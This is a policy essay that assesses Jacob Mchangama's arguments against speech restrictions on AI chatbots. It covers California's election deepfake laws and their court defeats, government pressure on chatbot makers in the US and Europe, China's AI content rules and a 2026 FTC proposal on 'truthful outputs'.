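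A narrower rule might target manipulation, one of the subjects of the podcast that DiResta and colleagues recorded with Mchangama and Shapiro. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The distinction is clear when someone lies on purpose, but less clear when a chatbot gives a user a long list of reasons, some of them false, and the user can't tell which.

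### Disclosure and labels

Mchangama had suggested one modest safeguard in February 2023, eight months before the Nashville symposium. Italy had just barred the maker of Replika, a "virtual companion" chatbot, from gathering data because of privacy breaches. *Sexting chatbot ban points to looming battle over AI rules* (Boyle and Benhamou, 2023), an AFP report published in the Jakarta Post on 12 February, quoted Mchangama as an opponent of tight controls on chatbots. He said that even if bots have no free-speech rights, governments shouldn't have unfettered power to suppress "even synthetic speech".

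Mchangama called transparency obligations the safest option for now, so that people would know whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. AFP described this as labelling, but he was talking about who is speaking and didn't propose labelling every AI-made picture or text. Such disclosure prevents one clear deception without restricting what a chatbot may discuss.

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI probably doesn't make people much harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their influence either. Teaching may work better than labelling. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports Mchangama's hope that people can learn to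 be sceptical, although building a lasting habit is harder than giving a short lesson in an experiment.

### California's election deepfake laws

The best-known test of his views on disinformation came from California. On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three measures against deceptive AI content in elections. In the announcement, Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024), he said that AI must not undermine public trust through disinformation. Two of the measures were soon in court:

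- **AB 2655** required large online platforms to block or label election deepfakes around the time of a vote. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, platforms also had to let residents report content they had missed, and candidates and officials could seek court orders against platforms that didn't comply.
- **AB 2839** let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. It covered realistic fake audio or video that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or, in some cases, to undermine confidence in the result. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer.

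Mchangama attacked the new legislation in an MSNBC op-ed ten days after the signing. He argued that it probably violated the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech, and that it rested on "exaggerated fears of AI disinformation". He cited researchers who had found that disinformation had smaller effects than feared, and an MIT study in which people could often recognise deepfakes. He believed this ability explained why widely shared deepfakes of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump had fooled nobody.

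Two weeks before the signing, Marc Berman, the legislator behind AB 2655, and Jonathan Mehta Stein of the campaign group California Common Cause had made the opposite case, arguing that a single deepfake just before polling day could swing a few thousand votes and decide a close election (Berman and Stein, 2024). This is a reasonable worry, because a correction that arrives after the vote is useless. But it concerns a possible harm, and an UnHerd report on California's efforts found little evidence that election deepfakes had had a significant impact. The report also quoted Nick Clegg of Meta as saying that AI had had little effect overall, though AB 2655 would have regulated companies like Meta.

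Parts of the op-ed need qualifying. Mchangama wrote that a deepfake of Harris had prompted Newsom's push, and Newsom did cite the video when he signed AB 2839. But legislators had introduced that bill in February, long before the video spread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Mchangama also wrote that the laws would ban parodies of Trump, but AB 2839 allowed parodies with a disclaimer. The MIT finding is also dated, since by September 2026 Simon could mention AI videos that nobody can tell from real footage as routine news.

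His legal prediction was more accurate. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported, but he didn't decide the free-speech question. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, he relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

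Later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He found that the law was too vague, that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and that it treated some speakers more harshly than others. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes to protect elections, but found that it had not chosen the least restrictive means. Mchangama was right that the law was constitutionally weak, but he took the danger of political deepfakes less seriously than Mendez did.

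Mendez also wrote in the ruling that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", partly because it could fill the whole screen on a phone. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, he pointed to alternatives such as crowd-sourced fact-checking and public education. These objections don't rule out telling people that they are talking to a machine, as Mchangama had suggested to AFP.

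Both laws applied to people who share deepfakes or to platforms that carry them, so they took effect at publication. Mchangama's argument from privacy is that offensive speech does its harm when it is published, so that argument doesn't explain why he opposed these laws. His opposition must therefore rest on his arguments that officials can't be trusted to define political falsehood and that the Constitution protects such falsehood.

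### Sexualised deepfakes and accountability

The dispute over Grok concerns a harm that is much easier to define. After people used the xAI chatbot to digitally undress others without their consent, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, accused the British government of trying to curb free speech. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, rejected the charge in *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (Full Fact, 2026). It called the case entirely one of public safety and personal freedom, and supported making it a priority offence to create or share such images.

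A guardrail against these images is consistent with where Mchangama draws the line, because it protects identifiable people and doesn't require anyone to judge an opinion. But it conflicts with his argument from privacy, since someone can create such an image without ever posting it. Grok refused no prompts in the think tank's 2025 test, but those prompts covered controversial opinions, so the test didn't measure whether Grok would refuse a request that it should, such as one for these images.

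Other critics think free-speech law already protects technology companies too well. In *AI Chatbots and the Future of Free Speech* (2026), an episode of The National Affairs Podcast, the lawyer John Ehrett discussed how courts have expanded free-speech law. According to the episode's notes, this expansion has made it impossible to hold technology companies accountable for obvious misconduct. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold those companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

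Mchangama can partly reply that he objects mainly to governments ordering filters in advance, which is different from courts awarding damages for proven injuries. But he hasn't explained when a company should pay damages, and his comparison with Microsoft Word suggests that it rarely should. Broad liability would also give companies a reason to refuse risky requests, which would bring back the overcautious chatbots he complains about.

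Mchangama also distinguishes creative AI, which helps people make and find things, from intrusive AI, which watches and controls them. In the First Amendment Watch interview, he contrasted generative AI with the Chinese model of surveillance, which combines AI with facial recognition and biometric data. He can therefore support strict limits on surveillance while opposing limits on text, so his free-speech position need not leave all AI unregulated, as some critics suspect. The distinction doesn't address objections about libel, persuasion or sexual images, which all involve creative AI.

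In 2026 Mchangama conceded more about the costs of speech, telling the political scientist Yascha Mounk that free speech "comes with harms and costs". But he argued that there is no evidence that Germany's hate-speech laws work, since right-wing extremism has grown while governments have tightened them. That is a fair challenge to the laws' defenders, but it doesn't prove the laws failed, because extremism might have grown faster without them. When Mounk asked why bots and foreign intelligence services should have free-speech rights, Mchangama defended anonymity with examples such as Voltaire and the *Federalist Papers*. Those examples explain why people need anonymity, but they don't explain why bots would need it.

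He proposed counter-speech to York as the alternative. He cited a movement of about 150,000 volunteers in 15 countries who answer hate speech online, and the crowd-sourced fact-checking that Taiwan pioneered and X adopted as Community Notes. These methods don't require agreement on an official definition of hate speech, so they avoid his main objection to broad guardrails. They depend on other people seeing the speech, so volunteers can correct a fake video of a candidate but not a false answer that a chatbot gives in a private conversation.

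## Government pressure on what chatbots say

In late 2025 Mchangama shifted his focus from the companies' own rules to government pressure on the companies. In four op-eds, three written with Calvet-Bademunt, he argued that governments across the political spectrum now try to shape chatbot answers through laws, purchasing rules, threats and public shaming.

The argument depends on three claims. Officials can change a company's product without issuing a legal order. Vague powers outlast the government that created them, and a later government may abuse them. Officials who demand "neutral" answers get to decide what counts as neutral.

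### Pressure without a legal order

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes a case of jawboning, or informal pressure from officials, from July 2025. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He threatened to accuse the companies of deceptive business practices and demanded documents that could have covered almost everything about how they train their models.

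The companies had a good legal defence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with a gun-rights group that accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its politics. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey likewise couldn't threaten a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank a president. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford said the formal rule doesn't matter if companies would rather appease officials than fight them.

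Bailey never sued. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* assumes that his letter put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but doesn't indicate that the company changed ChatGPT's answers. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used a social media case as evidence that pressure works. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its content rules. When a reporter asked Trump whether this was a response to his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, he answered "Probably". The case suggests that threats can move a company, though Trump had an interest in taking the credit. It doesn't show a company silencing anyone, because Meta's new rules allowed more speech.

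FIRE proposes a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. The law would expose private pressure but do less about the cases in Mchangama's op-eds, where officials mostly complained in public.

### The campaign against "woke AI"

The Trump administration's complaint began with a real failure by Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 depicted Black and Asian men as American founding fathers (Michigan Public, 2025). Google apologised and said it had overcorrected for diversity. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires AI models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

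In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that the company and the administration both wanted AI to benefit Americans and the country to keep its lead. He also complained of inaccurate claims about the company. In their MSNBC op-ed, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found it telling that the head of a $183 billion company had to reassure the government that its chatbot wouldn't spread "ideological bias". They concluded that the administration was pressing companies to adopt its definition of acceptable viewpoints, as it had done with broadcasters and universities.

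They described Sacks as accusing Anthropic of building "woke AI", but his complaint was also about lobbying. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he objected to the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2025), pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. The episode shows that Anthropic felt it had to answer an official's criticism in public, but not that it changed what Claude says.

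Two months later, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) read the order more carefully in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*. They contrasted its opening, which denounces diversity programmes as a destructive ideology, with its working provisions, which they called "technocratic and largely reasonable". The order covers only models the government buys, and companies can comply largely by disclosing specifications and test results. They still worried that developers would respond to the rhetoric as well as the rules. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently published work on political bias, "perhaps" because of the change of government. The companies could also have done so because their customers dislike biased chatbots.

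The order supports the point about neutrality, since it demands neutral models while naming one ideology as the enemy. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) also warned that the administration's ideological expectations threatened free speech. According to a philosopher's essay carried by ArcaMax, the order left companies free to do what they liked with their products, but made basic ethical protections look like politics instead of engineering by calling them "woke".

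The government used its purchasing power much more forcefully in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" and banned models with ideological "tuning", according to Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*. In late February he demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its tools. Prospect reported that Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". This showed that the government would punish a supplier for refusing its terms, though the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not which opinions Claude expressed.

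### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Mchangama opened his Persuasion op-ed with Senator Marsha Blackburn's demand that Google shut down its open model Gemma. At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2025, Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised false stories that Gemma had produced about her and Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. She made the demand after a Google executive said that such "hallucinations" were a known problem and that the company was working hard to reduce them. In a later letter to Google, Blackburn wrote that Gemma had falsely claimed both that Starbuck was accused of child rape and that she had defended him, and that it had invented serious criminal allegations against her.

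Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to Mchangama. He took this as a sign that governments have discovered how easily they can make companies censor AI. Of his American cases, this one has the clearest sequence of demand and response. Google also had its own reason to act, because a model that invents rape allegations about named people is a legal risk.

Blackburn wrote again on 19 November, rejecting Google's argument that it had dealt with the risk by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. She put the number of downloads at more than 200 million, although Blackburn (2025) worded this as 200 million people. She called the episode a "catastrophic failure of oversight" and part of a broader pattern of bias.

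Mchangama distinguished this kind of pressure from action against clearly illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. But a false accusation of rape isn't a controversial opinion either, and defamation law exists to deal with it. Blackburn's complaint was much stronger than Bailey's, which was about a ranking. Her remedy was weak because a shutdown also takes the model away from people using it for other purposes, while a correction, a filter for invented crimes or a libel suit would address the false story. A court would also have to examine the falsehood, the harm and the company's fault before ordering anything, which a senator at a hearing doesn't have to do.

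Still, lawsuits are slow, and someone a chatbot falsely calls a rapist may not find out for months. That is a good reason for companies to offer a quick way to report and correct false accusations, which would also give officials less excuse to step in.

### The Dutch warning

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. According to its *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, first in more than 56% of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time.

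In the Tech Policy Press article *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argued that Europeans who mocked Trump's demand for neutral AI were now making a similar demand. They pointed out that Europeans routinely consume partisan newspapers and talk shows, and asked why chatbots should meet a stricter standard. They also asked how anyone could measure neutrality without bias.

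The best defence of the warning is that it concerned accuracy more than opinion. The University of Amsterdam (2025) explained that some parties hardly ever appeared in the chatbots' advice, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. A newspaper that endorses a party is giving its own view, but a chatbot that names the wrong party when a voter lists her positions and asks for the closest match has failed at the task. The regulator didn't allege a plot and said the shortcomings were "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate", as quoted in TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

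The question about measurement still has some merit, because a voting tool's designers must choose which issues to include and how to weigh them. A chatbot's disagreement with StemWijzer therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot is wrong. It is harder to justify a chatbot leaving out a party that matches perfectly.

The regulator said that the bad advice affected the integrity of free and fair elections, according to International IDEA. That claim is less certain than its test results, because the tests didn't measure whether anyone voted differently. In a survey reported by AlgoSoc, 84% of Dutch people aged 55 and over said they were unlikely to ask AI for voting advice.

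Mchangama slightly overstated the story in Persuasion, where he wrote that the chatbots had tilted towards "far-left and far-right parties". TRT World placed the parties on the left and the far right, which is more accurate for GroenLinks-PvdA.

### Washington and The Hague

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt conceded that the Dutch and American complaints might aim at different outcomes. The measures also differ widely in force. The Dutch regulator published test results and advised voters, who could ignore the advice. Trump's order sets a condition for selling to the federal government, a very large customer. Blackburn wanted a product withdrawn for everyone, though a single senator has no power to order that.

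A public warning is also close to counter-speech, which Mchangama prefers as a response to bad information. The regulator told people why it thought the chatbots' answers were wrong and left them free to keep using the chatbots. If a free-speech group had published the same tests, he would have had little reason to object.

The regulator then argued that the voting advice might break the European Union's AI Act and shared its findings with the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. This strengthens the comparison, because a warning that might lead to a fine puts more pressure on a company than a warning alone.

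### Systemic risk and later governments

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include negative effects on "society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain these risks, but it lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among the possible ones without defining either term precisely, so a company facing a large fine has good reason to block anything doubtful. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt feared that the terms could cover legitimate arguments about immigration, Gaza or gender identity.

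They called this approach "preemptive safetyism", meaning that a government restricts AI output to prevent harms that nobody has shown. The label suits a rule against undefined "radicalising" content better than it suits the Dutch tests, in which the regulator had at least shown that the chatbots gave poor advice.

They found precedents in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, which also contains systemic-risk duties. Officials had threatened to close platforms during riots in France, treated disinformation about Gaza as illegal content, and threatened X over Elon Musk's interview with Trump in 2024. A post from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for internet research, suggests that when lawmakers dislike lawful speech, the most honest course may be to ban it openly so that courts can decide whether the ban is justified. A duty to reduce "risk" lets lawmakers avoid that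 decision and leaves companies to guess.

When the op-ed appeared, the Commission couldn't yet enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The duties also cover dangers unrelated to opinions, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, which the code of practice lists among the systemic risks.

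Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt proposed to "narrow or remove" the systemic-risk provisions. Removing them could weaken oversight of the dangers they address. Narrowing them to exclude lawful political speech would answer the free-speech objection while preserving more of that oversight.

The op-ed cites Turkey as an example of how an illiberal government might use vague powers. In July 2025, a Turkish court partially blocked Grok because it had produced content "insulting" to President Erdogan, to the country's founder, Kemal Ataturk, and to religious values. The op-ed doesn't say how xAI responded. The case shows what officials who dislike criticism may do to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the AI Act would make this easier, since Turkey is outside the EU and its court acted over insults.

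In "Brave New Restrictions", a late-2025 op-ed for IPS Journal that doesn't mention AI, Mchangama argued more generally that if far-right leaders win power, they will find a ready-made "template" for restricting their opponents' speech. The op-ed begins with C.J. Hopkins, an American playwright in Berlin who put a faint swastika over a face mask on a book cover to satirise Germany's Covid-19 policies. A court convicted him for tweeting the image, and armed police later searched his flat, apparently because he had published the book. Mchangama also wrote that the French government has banned 46 civil society organisations by decree under President Macron, some for harsh criticism or for failing to remove other people's hateful comments.

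Tom Keck, discussing Mchangama and Kosseff's 2026 book, objected that similar restrictions have "wildly different" effects in Germany and Turkey. He argued that courts in stable democracies eventually block many attempts at censorship, though he agreed that a failed prosecution can still frighten the press. Mchangama's own example of the United States fits this objection. He wrote in the same op-ed that the First Amendment is what holds back the Trump administration's worst policies, so protection depends heavily on whether courts remain strong enough to restrain the next government. Vague rules make it harder for courts to do so, because a judge can't easily find that an official has exceeded a power with no clear limits.

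### Six countries and China's model

The Future of Free Speech (2025) tried to compare governments more systematically in an October report. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama worked with local experts to assess laws and policies in six jurisdictions, covering general AI rules as well as rules on copyright, defamation, disinformation, hate speech and explicit content. The United States ranked first for protecting free expression, the EU a close second and China last, with Brazil, South Korea and India in between.

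The authors attributed America's lead to the First Amendment and light regulation, but called that lead "fragile". They worried about state laws as well as the "woke AI" campaign. Colorado's AI Act, which hadn't taken effect when they wrote, exempts chatbots from some duties if their usage policy prohibits "discriminatory or harmful" content. The Act doesn't define "harmful", so it encourages companies to write the kind of vague rule that the think tank has criticised since 2024.

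Brazil's constitution strongly protects expression, but its courts have become more willing to intervene. They temporarily blocked X in 2024 after it refused to ban accounts accused of spreading election misinformation. In 2025, the Supreme Court partly struck down a rule that had protected platforms from liability for users' posts.

A ranking based on laws and policies is a sensible way to compare formal protections. It is less suited to measuring jawboning, which often involves no law, so a country can rank first while its officials put heavy pressure on companies. The experts also had to judge how much a hate-speech law should count against a country, and a reader who thinks such laws protect vulnerable speakers would weigh them differently.

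China's last place in the ranking is easier to defend. Its rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict content that might subvert state power or disrupt social order. Training data must be "true" and "objective" but must not lead a model to harm China's image. Ge Chen, the legal scholar who wrote the report's China chapter, concluded that developers must in effect leave politically sensitive material out of their training data. DeepSeek's refusals show that companies comply with the rules.

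The Lawfare op-ed is mainly about exporting this system. On 26 July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that describes AI as a "public good for the international community", and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama urged democracies to answer with their own framework, which would recognise AI-generated content as protected expression, reject political demands for "unbiased" AI and clarify vague risk duties.

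They documented China's domestic censorship well but gave no example of another country adopting China's AI speech rules because of the plan. Chinese models may be a more likely way for those restrictions to spread. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argued that the party's information controls are built into Chinese models and can spread as people abroad adopt the models. A foreign company could therefore import Chinese restrictions without its government's agreement. Wang also found that China's governance framework makes no commitment to free expression or access to information.

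### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Lawfare op-ed had noted that a new executive order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to explain when state laws unlawfully force AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the agency reasons that AI companies advertise their products as giving the most reliable answer they can, so steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can amount to deception.

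Consumers do have an interest in knowing about hidden steering. But Bailey had used the same theory a year earlier to threaten companies over a ranking of presidents, and the theory works only if a government official decides which answer was correct.

The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) made this objection on 30 July. Mchangama's colleague Ashkhen Kazaryan signed them, so they are better evidence of the think tank's position than of his own. Kazaryan argued that developers exercise editorial discretion in choosing training material and shaping a model's behaviour, and that users have a right to receive the result. The First Amendment has no general exception for false speech, and the government can't force a private speaker to be balanced. Although the proposed statement wouldn't be binding, she expected companies to tune their systems "toward whatever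 the administration in power prefers".

In the press release, The Future of Free Speech (2026) quoted her as warning that every later administration would inherit the precedent. She also accused the FTC of condemning states for dictating AI outputs and then claiming the same power for the federal government.

Groups with different politics reached similar conclusions. EFF (2026) said that the proposal's vagueness and origins created the conditions for improper jawboning, and that its disclaimer system would worsen the constitutional problem. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that some state bills threaten free speech, but questioned the authority the agency invoked and the scope of its response.

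Kazaryan accepted that the FTC may act against concrete, material and falsifiable claims in advertising. On that view, the agency could probably pursue a company that promised never to favour a political party but secretly instructed its chatbot to favour one. It couldn't treat a general promise of helpful answers as a guarantee of neutrality when the company also warned that the answers may be wrong.
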